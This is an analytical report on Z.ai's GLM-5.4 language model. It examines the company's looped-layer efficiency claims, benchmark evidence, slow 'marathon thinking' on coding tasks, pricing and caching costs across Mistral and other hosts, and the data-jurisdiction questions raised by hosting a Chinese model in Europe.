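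Several news outlets have repeated the claim, but they all got it from Z.ai. 罗 took it from the company's official account on launch day, and IT之家 published it again when the API opened. 赵广立 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网*, stated it as fact when China's national supercomputing platform added the model on 3 December. 송 (2026), writing in Korean, was one of the few to question it, noting in the headline that the only figures were for a 30-billion-parameter model (*즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*).

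The claim is also hard to test because models of the same size can perform very differently. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 both have 744 billion parameters, yet GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher on the same version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). A model with 2 trillion parameters could be excellent or mediocre, depending on its training. To make the claim testable, Z.ai would have to name the larger models it means and publish results for them and GLM-5.4 on the same tests.

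### The experiment with 30 billion parameters

Z.ai's only controlled test of the loop compared looped and ordinary versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as the full-size base model. Both versions had the same number of parameters, but the looped one took about 10% more total training computation. With thinking mode on, the looped version scored higher on all five tests that Z.ai reported.

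| Test | What it measures | Ordinary (%) | Looped (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 | 17% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 | 12% |
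| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 | 7% |

The last column shows the gain divided by the ordinary model's share of wrong answers. This makes the tests easier to compare, since a model that scores 72% has less room to improve than one that scores 19%. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the ordinary model got 52.42% wrong and the looped model gained 8.68 points, about a sixth of that.

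The largest gain in percentage points, on AIME25, is also one of the least certain because the test has only 30 problems. The looped model solved an average of 9.1 of them, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary one. Judging by the exact percentages, these appear to be averages over eight attempts at each problem. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on individual problems, but a different set of 30 could easily have given a gain of 5 or 17 percentage points. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its smaller gain is roughly 400 more correct answers, well beyond chance. The other four results were also in the looped model's favor, so it was almost certainly better than the ordinary one.

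It is less clear that the loop caused all of the difference. Some of the extra training may have taught the model things it would have learned without a loop. Ten per cent more computation usually improves a model only slightly, but the effect can be larger if the extra training uses especially good data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A stricter experiment would have given the ordinary model the same extra computation on the same data. Maier also considers the comparison sensible, but points out that Z.ai ran it itself and did not give both models the same amount of computation.

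The looped model also uses more computation for every token it writes. This may not matter to customers who pay by the token, but a host has to provide the processors. The host could instead use those processors to let the ordinary model reason for longer, or to have it answer several times and take the most common answer. Z.ai's figures don't show whether looping beats these methods when each uses the same amount of computation.

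The experiment also leaves unclear which kinds of task benefit from looping. Thinking Machines Lab found that looping helped its research model with long texts but not with factual knowledge. Z.ai's scores rose 11 points in mathematics and only 3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad subject test, which appears to fit this pattern, but the two gains are almost the same as a share of errors. Many MMLU-Pro questions also require calculation as well as knowledge, so a test of short factual questions would separate the two abilities better.

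### What the small model can tell us about the large one

The ordinary 30-billion-parameter model was weak, and even the looped version scored only 56% on GPQA-Diamond and 48% on AA-LCR. Full-size GLM-5.2 had already scored 89% and 71% in tests by Artificial Analysis. If the loop removed the same share of errors from a model as good as GLM-5.2, that model's scores would rise to about 91% on GPQA-Diamond and 75% on AA-LCR. These improvements would be useful, but much smaller than the gains in Z.ai's table.

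The benefit at full size could be smaller still. The small model scored 19% on AIME25 in thinking mode, which suggests it had received little reasoning training, because fully trained models of that size do much better. A model that is good at written reasoning can make up for a shallow network by writing down intermediate results and building on them. The loop may therefore have given the small model an ability that the full-size one already gets from written reasoning. But the loop could also work better at full size, where each layer has learned more that a second pass could use. Z.ai tried the loop at four sizes but published scores for only one. Results from the other three would show whether the gain grows or shrinks as models get larger.

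The experiment can show that looping helped, but not how many extra parameters would give the same gain, because it compared models of only one size. At the ratio Z.ai claims, a looped model with 30 billion parameters should match an ordinary one with 80 to 120 billion. Z.ai could have tested this by training ordinary models of those sizes on the same data and checking which one the looped model matched.

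Publishing the weights would help somewhat. Researchers could run GLM-5.4 on any test without relying on Z.ai. They could also switch off the second pass and see how far the scores fell. But Z.ai trained the later layers on vectors that had been through the loop twice, so some of the drop would come from giving those layers unfamiliar input. The fairest comparison would be with an unlooped model that had otherwise received the same training, and only Z.ai could supply one cheaply.

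### The comparison with GLM-5.3

Z.ai's developer documentation contains the only figures for the full-size model that the company had published by late November. In direct comparisons with GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 won 51.1%, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Leaving out the ties, its win rate is

51.1 / (51.1 + 23.1) ≈ 68.9%.

Counting each tie as half a win gives about 64%. Both figures are fair summaries, but neither measures how often the upgrade would make a difference to a customer. GLM-5.4 did no better than the model it replaced in 48.8% of the comparisons, and it did worse in almost a quarter of all comparisons.

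GLM-5.4's lead, wins minus losses, is 28 percentage points, but Z.ai did not publish the number of comparisons. With 50 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 23 points, so the true lead could be from 5 to 51. With 1,000, the margin would be about 5. Even a large number of comparisons can be misleading if they cover only a few tasks. If 50 people each judged the same 20 pairs of websites, there would be 1,000 verdicts but only 20 websites from each model.

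The result also depends on which tasks the comparison used. Z.ai promotes GLM-5.4 for what it calls generalised coding, which is using code to make things such as videos, games and 3D models. If the comparison consisted mainly of such tasks, it would be weak evidence of how well the model can find a fault in an insurer's claims software. GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so a fair comparison can't have included tasks that depend on reading an image.

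It is also unknown who or what decided the winner. For a programming task, a set of tests would be fairly objective. People might choose the more attractive of two websites without noticing that its form was broken. Developers often use another language model as the judge, which is fast and cheap, but such judges can favour long answers or a familiar style. Z.ai doesn't say whether both models worked at the same effort setting. If GLM-5.4 thought for much longer, some of its wins may have come from the extra time.

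A company that already uses GLM-5.3 can get a more relevant answer by giving both models the same tasks from its own work. It could run them at the same effort, hide which model produced each result, and record the time and tokens used. By the calculation above, 50 tasks would be just about enough to detect a lead as large as the one Z.ai reports.

### Trials by outsiders

The published trials are small and mostly concern visual work. 李娜 (2026), in *实测GLM-5.4*, an article for the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a handful of creative tasks. The testers preferred GLM-5.4's night-time city scene, the layout of the controls in its game and the motion in its video. This is the most favourable outside evidence so far, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available. However, these preferences are a matter of taste, and a good-looking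 game can be easier to make than a reliable one.

Willison asks every new model to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. At maximum effort, GLM-5.4 drew a recognisable pelican, but the bicycle had an odd connection at the front and didn't look as if it could steer. He judged the drawings similar in quality to GLM-5.3's at all three effort levels. One drawing task isn't enough to rank two models, but this one shows that GLM-5.4's improvement won't be visible in every task.

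Willison also noticed that the style of the drawings changed sharply from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 but hardly at all from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the change between them must have come from post-training. The similarity between GLM-5.3's and GLM-5.4's drawings is therefore weak evidence that Z.ai reused much of GLM-5.3's post-training for GLM-5.4.

Z.ai's own demonstrations are more impressive. They include a music video that the model produced and narrated through code, a six-axis robot arm designed in the engineering program FreeCAD, a complete game and an interactive 3D scene. Z.ai chose these examples itself, as it did with the Linux desktop that GLM-5.1 built.

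### KingBench 4 and the overlong reasoning

The clearest outside measurement is the time GLM-5.4 took on KingBench 4, a set of coding tasks run by a third party. At maximum effort it took 431 minutes, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon took 109. Maier, citing a report by the news site TechRepublic, mentions the fourfold difference as a sign that GLM-5.4 thinks for too long. The number of requests to each model shows how the time was spent.

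| | GLM-5.4 | Gemini 4 Neon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 431 minutes | 109 minutes | 4.0 |
| Requests | 1,128 | 244 | 4.6 |
| Average time per request | 22.9 seconds | 26.8 seconds | 0.9 |

A coding agent makes one request for each decision it needs from the model. GLM-5.4 took more than seven hours to finish the whole set because the agent made 1,128 requests. It took slightly less time per request than Gemini, so slow responses don't explain the gap. At the same average speed, 244 requests would have taken about 93 minutes.

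The two models ran with different tools and settings, which could account for part of the difference. One coding tool may let a model open five files with a single request, while another requires a separate request for each. A higher effort setting may also lead a model to make more requests to check its work. The run measures each model together with its software, so a different tool might narrow the gap.

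The results fit Z.ai's acknowledgement that GLM-5.4 tends to get caught in "marathon thinking", long stretches in which it reflects on its work and corrects itself. On KingBench 4, the model seems to have spent the extra time mainly on more rounds of work rather than on very long answers. The average request took 22.9 seconds, which is enough time to produce at most about 4,600 tokens at Z.ai's top speed of 200 tokens per second, or about 1,800 at peak-time speeds. A few requests could still have been much longer than the average.

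Extra rounds can be expensive because the agent usually resends the earlier part of the session with each request. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the model receives a total of 55,000 input tokens over 10 steps but about 1.08 million over 46 steps, which is nearly 20 times the input for 4.6 times the steps. Most of it is cached input, which costs less, but the bill can still grow faster than the number of requests.

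A Chinese reviewer had a similar impression. 钛媒体's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, a hands-on test published four days after the release, concluded in its headline that the model really does think a lot and work slowly. Its subtitle compares the thinking to falling asleep. The reviewer was a heavy user of GLM-5.3-Flash, a much smaller model, and may have been used to faster replies.

GLM-5 models already reasoned at length before the loop. GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, more than other open models, according to Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3 averaged 24.9 minutes and $5.01 per task on a later version of the index, and Artificial Analysis' model page *GLM-5.3* describes it as "notably slow per task". The loop is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of GLM-5.4's slowness.

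In the 30-billion-parameter experiment, the looped model wrote between 2% and about 15% fewer tokens than the ordinary one, mostly because its reasoning was shorter. This is compatible with the reports of very long thinking, because the experiment used questions that a model answers in one go, whereas a coding agent can run for hours and determines when the work is finished. A 15% reduction in tokens is also small next to a fourfold difference in requests.

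The shorter answers don't necessarily save computation either. For short prompts, the second pass adds about 35% to the work per token. If GLM-5.4 writes 15% fewer tokens, the total is

0.85 × 1.35 ≈ 1.15,

or 15% more computation per answer than without the loop. With a saving of only 2%, it would be about 32% more. A customer who pays for output by the token would benefit from the shorter answer, while the host would bear the extra work unless it charged more.

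Z.ai says the long thinking makes GLM-5.4 more accurate, which is believable because *GLM-5.3* lists a score of 32 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort and 23 at low effort. The extra reasoning is worth having when a mistake would be serious or the task can run overnight. A lower setting is a sensible starting point for renaming a variable or writing a short script. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of GLM-5.4's effort levels on a large set of tasks, so users will have to find the right setting by trial and error.

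### Long texts, images and security

One of GLM-5.4's main selling points is that it accepts a million tokens, but no scores have been published for the full-size model at that length. The closest evidence is the small model's gain on AA-LCR, where each question requires reading roughly 100,000 tokens of documents. If the small model used the same shared cache as GLM-5.4, this result is mildly reassuring, because the second pass was still useful when it had to rely on first-pass entries for most of the text. The result doesn't show what happens at a million tokens.

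A good test at full length would require the model to find and connect distant passages, not just find one sentence hidden in a million tokens. Testers might change a setting in one file of a large program, place the code that depends on it hundreds of thousands of tokens away, and ask the model why the program fails. Running the same task at 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens would show where the model's accuracy begins to fall.

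Image input is even less well tested. All five tests in Z.ai's experiment use only text, and the trials by Willison and 李娜 concern pictures, games and videos that the model made by writing code. A model that can draw a convincing city this way may still misread a screenshot. For a coding agent, relevant tests would include copying an error message correctly from an image, finding a misplaced button and rebuilding a page from a design. GLM-5.3-Flash, which already accepts images, would be the natural comparison.

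There appear to be no published scores for GLM-5.4 on finding or exploiting software flaws, or on how reliably it refuses harmful requests. It builds on the same base model as GLM-5.3, which was about as good as leading closed models at finding known flaws, so it would be surprising if GLM-5.4 were much worse. Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights for safety hardening also suggests that the company sees some risk.

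### GLM-5.3 as a baseline

As of 4 December, GLM-5.4 did not appear to have a score from Artificial Analysis, the research group Epoch AI or Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Z.ai does not seem to have released a benchmark table with the API either. Without shared tests, any ranking of GLM-5.4 against other leading models would be a guess. Its predecessor is included in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October.

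| Model | Maker | Weights at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Not yet released | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |

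GLM-5.3 tied for first among open-weight models but was 26 points behind the overall leader. GLM-5.4 would need to gain 14 points to match Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai previously gained 11 points without changing the model's size, but on an older version of the index with different tests.

GLM-5.3 scored 60 points on version 4.1.1 of the index and 32 on version 5, although the model had not become worse. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. About 60% of version 5 uses private questions or withheld answers, which developers can't train on. Its tests are also harder, so it isn't clear how much of the wider gap comes from the private questions and withheld answers. Either way, any high scores Z.ai publishes on public tests would be weaker evidence than results on private ones.

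Z.ai sells GLM-5.4 mainly for coding, so some parts of the overall score will be more informative than the total. FrontierCode 2.0 contains 132 private tasks from real software projects and counts a change as successful only if the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 28%, so GLM-5.3 can't have done better than that. The gap varies between coding tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%.

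The index could also help show what the loop does. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions, is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. If the loop mainly improves reasoning, GLM-5.4 should score clearly higher than GLM-5.3 on the reasoning half and only slightly higher on the knowledge half. If GLM-5.4 really matches ordinary networks with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, it should improve on both halves, because larger networks can also store more facts.

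## The launch on Mistral Cloud, 2 December 2026

Mistral put GLM-5.4 on sale before anyone had published a full set of test scores for it. The terms of sale were clearer than the model's performance. In its announcement, Mistral made this offer:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Model name in API requests | zai-glm-5-4 |
| Where it runs | EU regional endpoints |
| Context window | Up to 1 million tokens |
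| Longest reply | 128,000 tokens |
| Accepted input | Text and images |
| Functions | Thinking mode, function calling, structured output, context caching |
| Input | $1.40 per million tokens |
| Cached input | $0.14 per million tokens |
| Output | $4.40 per million tokens |
| Capacity | On demand, committed usage or dedicated |

Structured output makes the model reply in a format the customer defines. For example, a program that reads invoices can require the supplier, date and amount in separate fields and copy them straight into a database. With context caching, Mistral keeps its processed version of a prompt for a while, so the next request can reuse it at a tenth of the price.

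An agent can send about 870,000 tokens and still leave room for the longest possible reply, if the reply counts towards the context window, as is usual. Mistral lists no separate price for images and presumably bills them as input. A screenshot of 1,120 by 840 pixels would be roughly 1,200 tokens with a typical image encoder and would cost less than a fifth of a cent.

On-demand customers pay for each token, with no commitment. Committed-usage customers normally promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount or assured access. Dedicated capacity reserves processors for one customer, which makes sense for heavy, steady use because idle processors cost as much as busy ones. Mistral's announcement gives prices only for on-demand use and refers customers planning large deployments to its sales team.

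Customers may pay 10% more than the prices in the table, because GLM-5.4 is available only on Mistral's EU endpoints and regional endpoints normally cost that much more than the global one. If the surcharge applies, a million tokens cost $1.54 for input, $0.154 for cached input and $4.84 for output. Mistral gave only the list price in its announcement, so a customer would have to check the first invoice or ask beforehand.

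Mistral charged the same list price for GLM-5.4 as for GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did the same on its own service. Z.ai last raised prices in this line with GLM-5.1. Its price list, *Pricing*, has GLM-5 at $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, and GLM-5.1 at $1.40 and $4.40. GLM-5.3 still cost the same as GLM-5.1 in August, according to LLM Reference's *GLM-5.3 on Z.ai* (2026). GLM-5.4 needs between 13% and 35% more computation per token than a version without the loop, so at an unchanged price a host probably earns less on each token unless it has saved money elsewhere.

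### Two mistakes in the announcement

The "context and output limits" row in Mistral's table reads "Up to 1M tokens in, 750B Active Parameters". The second half should be the output limit, which Mistral correctly gives as 128,000 tokens a few lines earlier. Someone apparently pasted in the model's size instead and mislabelled it, since 750 billion is roughly the total number of parameters, not the active number.

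Only about 40 billion of the model's 750 billion parameters are active for each token, or 54 billion if the looped layers count twice. If all of them were active, each token would need around 14 times as much computation, and Mistral could hardly sell the model at GLM-5.3's price.

The other mistake is the label "Text-to-text" at the bottom of the page. GLM-5.4 accepts images, as Mistral states several times in the same announcement. The label would have been right for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so Mistral may have copied it from an earlier entry. If a customer's software uses such labels to decide which model gets an image, it could wrongly exclude GLM-5.4. A developer can check by sending the model a screenshot and asking what it shows.

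### What "day zero" means

GLM-5.4 has two release dates, and Mistral's "day zero" refers to the later one. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Z.ai opened the model to all Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November and gave many of them 1.5 times their usual quota for it. The model also went live that day in the coding tools ZCode (Z.ai), Trae (ByteDance), WorkBuddy (Tencent) and Qoder (Alibaba). Z.ai said the API would follow after a safety assessment.

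GLM-5.4 was not yet available to regular customers through Z.ai's API that day, but Willison reached it there with the key from a Coding Plan subscription he had bought. Accounts of the API's status seem to conflict because subscribers and regular customers use the same API address.

IT之家 reported the opening of the general API at 14:40 Beijing time (7:40 in Paris) on 2 December. Z.ai's earlier statement implies that the company considered the safety assessment complete by then, but it does not appear to have published any findings.

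ByteDance's cloud, Volcano Engine, opened its GLM-5.4 API at almost the same time. Another ByteDance product, 豆包工作 (Doubao Work), was already offering the model to its subscribers, according to 第一财经. By the next morning, several smaller hosts were selling it too, and Amazon's Bedrock followed on 4 December.

Mistral's customers got GLM-5.4 on the same day as Z.ai's regular API customers, though nine days after Z.ai's subscribers. GLM-5.2 had reached Mistral's cloud about eight weeks after Z.ai released it, and GLM-5.3 at most a month after its weights became public. A company that already used GLM-5.3 through Mistral could try the new version by changing the model name in its requests.

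### Who had the weights

Mistral describes the outside models on its cloud as "open-weight", but it is unclear whether GLM-5.4 met that description on 2 December. Nine days earlier, Z.ai had said only that it planned to release the weights responsibly. *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price-comparison page from ModelIndex.ai, also labels the model "open weights" but doesn't name a licence. Z.ai does not seem to have announced a download or a licence by 4 December. The two labels could be based on a release that attracted little notice, or just as easily on Z.ai's plan to release the weights.

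The hosts must have had the weights. Mistral says it serves the model on European infrastructure, which it could not do by passing requests on to Z.ai. The smaller hosts also seem to run their own copies. Z.ai, Baseten and Crusoe store the model's numbers in FP8, a format that takes one byte per number. Inferact, a company founded by developers of the vLLM software for running models, uses a related format, MXFP8, in which small blocks of numbers each have their own scale. A company that only resold Z.ai's service could not choose the format.

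Z.ai probably gave the hosting companies the weights, or at least the code, before 2 December. To run GLM-5.4, a host has to change software written for GLM-5.3 so that it runs 28 layers twice, applies the gates and makes the second pass read the first pass's cache. Then the host has to test the result, because a small error in any of these steps could make the answers worse without causing a visible failure. So many companies are unlikely to have done all this within hours of a public release. If they did have early access, Mistral was not the only company to get it.

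The licence for GLM-5.4 is just as uncertain. The model page for *GLM-5.3* lists its licence as "glm-5.3", a name that ties the terms to that version. Z.ai could write new terms for GLM-5.4 or reuse the existing ones, in which case Mistral would probably need no permission. A host that received the weights early would have had to agree terms with Z.ai privately, possibly including a fee or a share of revenue. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai appears to have disclosed such an agreement.

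This affects customers who chose GLM-5.3 partly because they could run it elsewhere. If Mistral raised its price for GLM-5.3 or dropped the model, a customer with enough hardware could download the weights and run the model themselves. GLM-5.4 customers can't count on that until Z.ai publishes the weights under a licence that allows it. Until then, they would need to find another host if they wanted to leave Mistral and keep using the model.

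### What a coding session costs

Suppose a coding agent makes 40 requests while it repairs a program. Each request contains 200,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier steps, of which 195,000 are the same as before and 5,000 are new. The model writes 2,000 tokens each time. The cost in dollars is

n × (c × p₁ + u × p₂ + o × p₃) / 1,000,000

where *n* is the number of requests, *c*, *u* and *o* are the cached, new and output tokens in each one, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their prices per million. The table uses the list prices of early December.

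| | Tokens | Mistral | Z.ai | Mistral's prices without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 7,800,000 | $1.09 | $2.03 | $10.92 |
| New input | 200,000 | $0.28 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Output | 80,000 | $0.35 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Total | | $1.72 | $2.66 | $11.55 |

Mistral and Z.ai charge the same for new input and output, but the session costs 54% more at Z.ai because Z.ai charges more for cached input, at $0.26 per million tokens. Z.ai's *Pricing* also has a separate column for storing cached input. Storage was free "for a limited time" in May, so Z.ai may charge for it later.

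Caching saves so much because the host can skip nearly all of the reading. The keys and values of the first 195,000 tokens are already in memory, and the model has to compute only those of the last 5,000. But the memory itself is expensive. At one byte per number, the main cache for 200,000 tokens takes up

200,000 tokens × 78 layers × 576 numbers ≈ 9 gigabytes.

A server with eight H200 cards can hold about 40 such sessions in memory alongside the model's weights. While the programmer reads the model's last answer, her session's cache occupies memory that another customer could use. Hosts therefore delete caches after a while or move them to slower memory.

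The host can also reuse a cache only up to the first token that changes, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. Some agent software puts the current time at the top of every prompt, so the host would have to process all 200,000 tokens again for each request, and the session would cost close to $11.55. Moving the time to the end of the prompt solves the problem.

The $1.72 figure assumes that the cache works for every request, including the first. If nobody has sent the same text before, the first request has nothing to reuse and the total rises to $1.97. Each later failure adds 25 cents, almost six times the usual cost of a request. With four failures in 40 requests, the session would cost $2.71 at Mistral, slightly more than at Z.ai with a cache that never fails. The reliability of a host's cache can therefore matter as much as the host's prices. Customers can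 measure that reliability if the host reports the number of cached tokens with each reply, as many do.

Real sessions also tend to start small. An agent that began with 5,000 tokens and added 5,000 with each request would reach 200,000 only at the end of the session. It would send about half as much text in total, and the session would cost $1.18 at Mistral.

Long thinking raises the cost, since hosts usually bill the model's reasoning as output. If GLM-5.4 wrote 10,000 tokens per request instead of 2,000, output would cost $1.76 and the whole session $3.13. Lowering the effort setting could then save more than switching to a cheaper host.

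Mistral's optional services cost extra. The regional surcharge would raise the cost of the original session to $1.90. Priority Tier, at 1.75 times the list price, would raise it to $3.02, or to between $3.19 and $3.32 with the surcharge, depending on how Mistral combines the two. Even $3.32 is less than a third of the cost without caching.

Context caching keeps a processed copy of the prompt on the host's machines after the reply. Mistral advertises both context caching and zero data retention for GLM-5.4, but its announcement doesn't explain how long a cache lasts or how caching fits with the promise not to store inputs. Many providers keep caches only in working memory and delete them within minutes or hours. A bank or hospital would want Mistral to commit to this in writing.

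### Other hosts

On the morning of 3 December, less than a day after the general API opened, ModelIndex.ai listed seven companies selling GLM-5.4. The list is incomplete because it omits Mistral and Volcano Engine. The table shows the cost of the 40-request session at Mistral and six of the listed companies. The seventh, Modal, also charges $1.40 for input.

| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the session |
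|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | $1.20 | $0.10 | $4.00 | $1.34 |
| Mistral | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | $1.72 |
| Baseten | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | $1.72 |
| Z.ai | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2.66 |
| Crusoe | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2.66 |
| Friendli | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2.66 |
| Inferact | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $2.66 |

Most hosts copied Z.ai's prices. Mistral and Baseten reduced only the price of cached input. This is an effective way to attract coding-agent traffic, because most of what coding agents send is repeated text. The discount makes little difference to a customer who sends a different document each time. For a request with 50,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, Mistral and Z.ai both charge about 8 cents.

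Prime Intellect had the lowest price in all three categories. The session costs 38 cents less there than on Mistral, or 56 cents less if Mistral adds the regional surcharge. A team that runs 1,000 such sessions a month would save about $380 to $560. A European company may consider the difference a small price for having its code processed in Europe, but a hobbyist working on public code has little reason to pay it.

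Hosts can differ in the number format they use for the model's weights, as well as in price. A host that stores the weights less precisely can run the model on cheaper hardware, but the answers may get worse. Prime Intellect and Friendli have no entry for their number format, and Mistral didn't mention one in its announcement. For GLM-5.2, Mistral stated in its documentation that it served the model without modifications. Customers could reasonably ask for the same assurance about GLM-5.4, and any host that charges much less than the others should be able to explain how.

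The page has no speed measurements for GLM-5.4 yet, and its reliability figures cover too short a period to be very useful. It lists Z.ai's uptime as 88% and Baseten's as 100%. If the figures go back to when the API opened, Z.ai's service was down for nearly three hours. Many services have problems on the first day of a popular release, so a few weeks of data would be a better basis for choosing a host.

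ModelIndex.ai doesn't list where each host processes requests. Most of the companies in the table are American, but their servers may be in other countries, and some hosts let customers choose a region by contract. The site also lists image input for the model as a whole rather than for each host. Hosts sometimes launch a new model with text only and add images later, so a customer who needs image input should test it with the host before signing a contract.

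Volcano Engine is a natural choice for companies that work in China. 第一财经 mentions its support for images but not its prices. Bedrock will appeal to companies that already keep their code and data with Amazon, because they can use the model under their existing contract and security settings. Amazon has a revenue-sharing agreement with Z.ai for GLM-5.3, so its costs for GLM-5.4 may differ from those of a small host.

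Individual programmers can also subscribe to Z.ai's Coding Plan, which charges a fixed fee for a limited amount of use. Someone who uses most of the quota may pay less than with any of these hosts. However, their code goes to Z.ai, and a subscription meant for coding tools is poorly suited to supporting a company's own product.

### GLM-5.4 or Mistral Large 4

Mistral presents GLM-5.4 as a second option alongside its own Mistral Large 4 and recommends both for coding and long agent tasks. It does not compare their prices, sizes or scores. The URL of its Large 4 page ends in "oss", the usual abbreviation for open-source software, which suggests that Mistral has released that model's weights. Without results for both models on the same tests, there is no good basis for calling either one better at coding.

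A company can find out which works better on its own code, and the common API makes this fairly easy. It can give both models the same 50 repair jobs and record the cost and the number of successes. If failed attempts are repeated until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished job is

cost per attempt / success rate.

Suppose GLM-5.4 costs $1.72 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while Large 4 costs $2.40 and succeeds 90% of the time. (Apart from the $1.72, these numbers are invented.) A finished job would cost $2.87 with GLM-5.4 and $2.67 with Large 4, so Large 4 would be cheaper overall even though each attempt costs more.

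Staff time usually matters more than either figure. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to discover that a repair doesn't work, each failure costs $10 on top of the tokens. In this example, GLM-5.4 would fail about 0.67 times per finished job, adding $6.67, and Large 4 about 0.11 times, adding $1.11. A model that failed that much more often would be a worse choice even if it were free.

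Some customers can decide without a test. A public body whose rules exclude Chinese models will choose Large 4. A company that wants Mistral to train the model further on the company's data might also choose it, since Mistral knows how it built Large 4 and has the original training setup. GLM-5.4 is the easier choice for a team that has adapted its prompts and tools to GLM-5.3. The team should still repeat its tests, because GLM-5.4 did worse than GLM-5.3 in almost a quarter of Z.ai's own comparisons.

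Companies can also use both models. As Mistral argued when it opened its cloud to outside models, companies increasingly combine several models in one system. It is best to assign whole jobs to each model rather than switch in the middle of one, because the two can't share a cache. After a switch, GLM-5.4 would have to process a 200,000-token session from the beginning, which costs 28 cents instead of about 3.

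How long each model will stay available also matters. Mistral decides when to replace Large 4, but its supply of new GLM models depends on Z.ai, which releases them every few months. Mistral retired GLM-5.2 for new projects after seven weeks and gave no end date for GLM-5.3 in its December announcement. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.4, it said its next model would be much larger and would arrive soon, 第一财经 reported. A larger model would need more memory and probably cost more to host, so customers who like GLM-5.4's price may want Mistral to keep it after the successor appears. Those planning to use it for a year or more should ask for a minimum availability period in the contract.

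## What European hosting of a Chinese model changes

Mistral's *GLM-5.4 is now available* recommends the model to "enterprises seeking sovereign AI solutions". A customer might take that to mean control over its data, the supply of the model or the model's behaviour. Hosting in Europe helps a lot with control over data and somewhat with control over supply. It helps very little with control over behaviour, because Z.ai's training shapes the model's answers wherever the model runs.

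In August, Mistral AI wrote that control over where AI runs is "only one part of AI sovereignty" and praised open weights because they let customers inspect and adapt a model. Customers who use GLM-5.4 through Mistral's API can't do either, because Mistral has the weights and customers receive only the model's answers.

### Who can demand the data

Suppose a German insurer's coding agent sends GLM-5.4 a database error together with the policyholder records that caused it. If the insurer uses Z.ai's own service, those records go to a company based in Beijing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to hand over data that the police or state security need for an investigation. Storing the records outside China wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the authorities could still pressure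 the parent company.

The Chinese government says it doesn't ask companies to hand over data stored abroad if that would break local law. Outsiders don't know how often it uses these powers on AI companies, so the insurer can't estimate the risk from the law alone.

European law would also require the insurer to show that its own safeguards protect the records in China, because the European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate. This is difficult even for large companies. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because TikTok had not shown that Europeans' data was properly protected when staff in China accessed it remotely.

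If the insurer uses Mistral's European endpoint, Z.ai never receives the records and has nothing to hand over. French courts and investigators can order Mistral to produce what it has stored. American authorities may also be able to obtain the records, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if stored abroad. This covers any American subcontractor that handles the data, and it might cover Mistral, which does business in the US. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval.

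| Authorities | Prompt sent to Z.ai | Prompt sent to Mistral's European endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Can order Z.ai to hand over what it holds | Get nothing from Z.ai, which never receives the prompt |
| French and other European | Would struggle to enforce an order in China | Can order Mistral to hand over what it has stored |
| American | Can order any American supplier that holds the data | Can order American subcontractors, and perhaps Mistral |

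How much data an order would produce depends on what Mistral has kept. By default, Mistral keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days. With zero data retention, it keeps little more than account and billing records.

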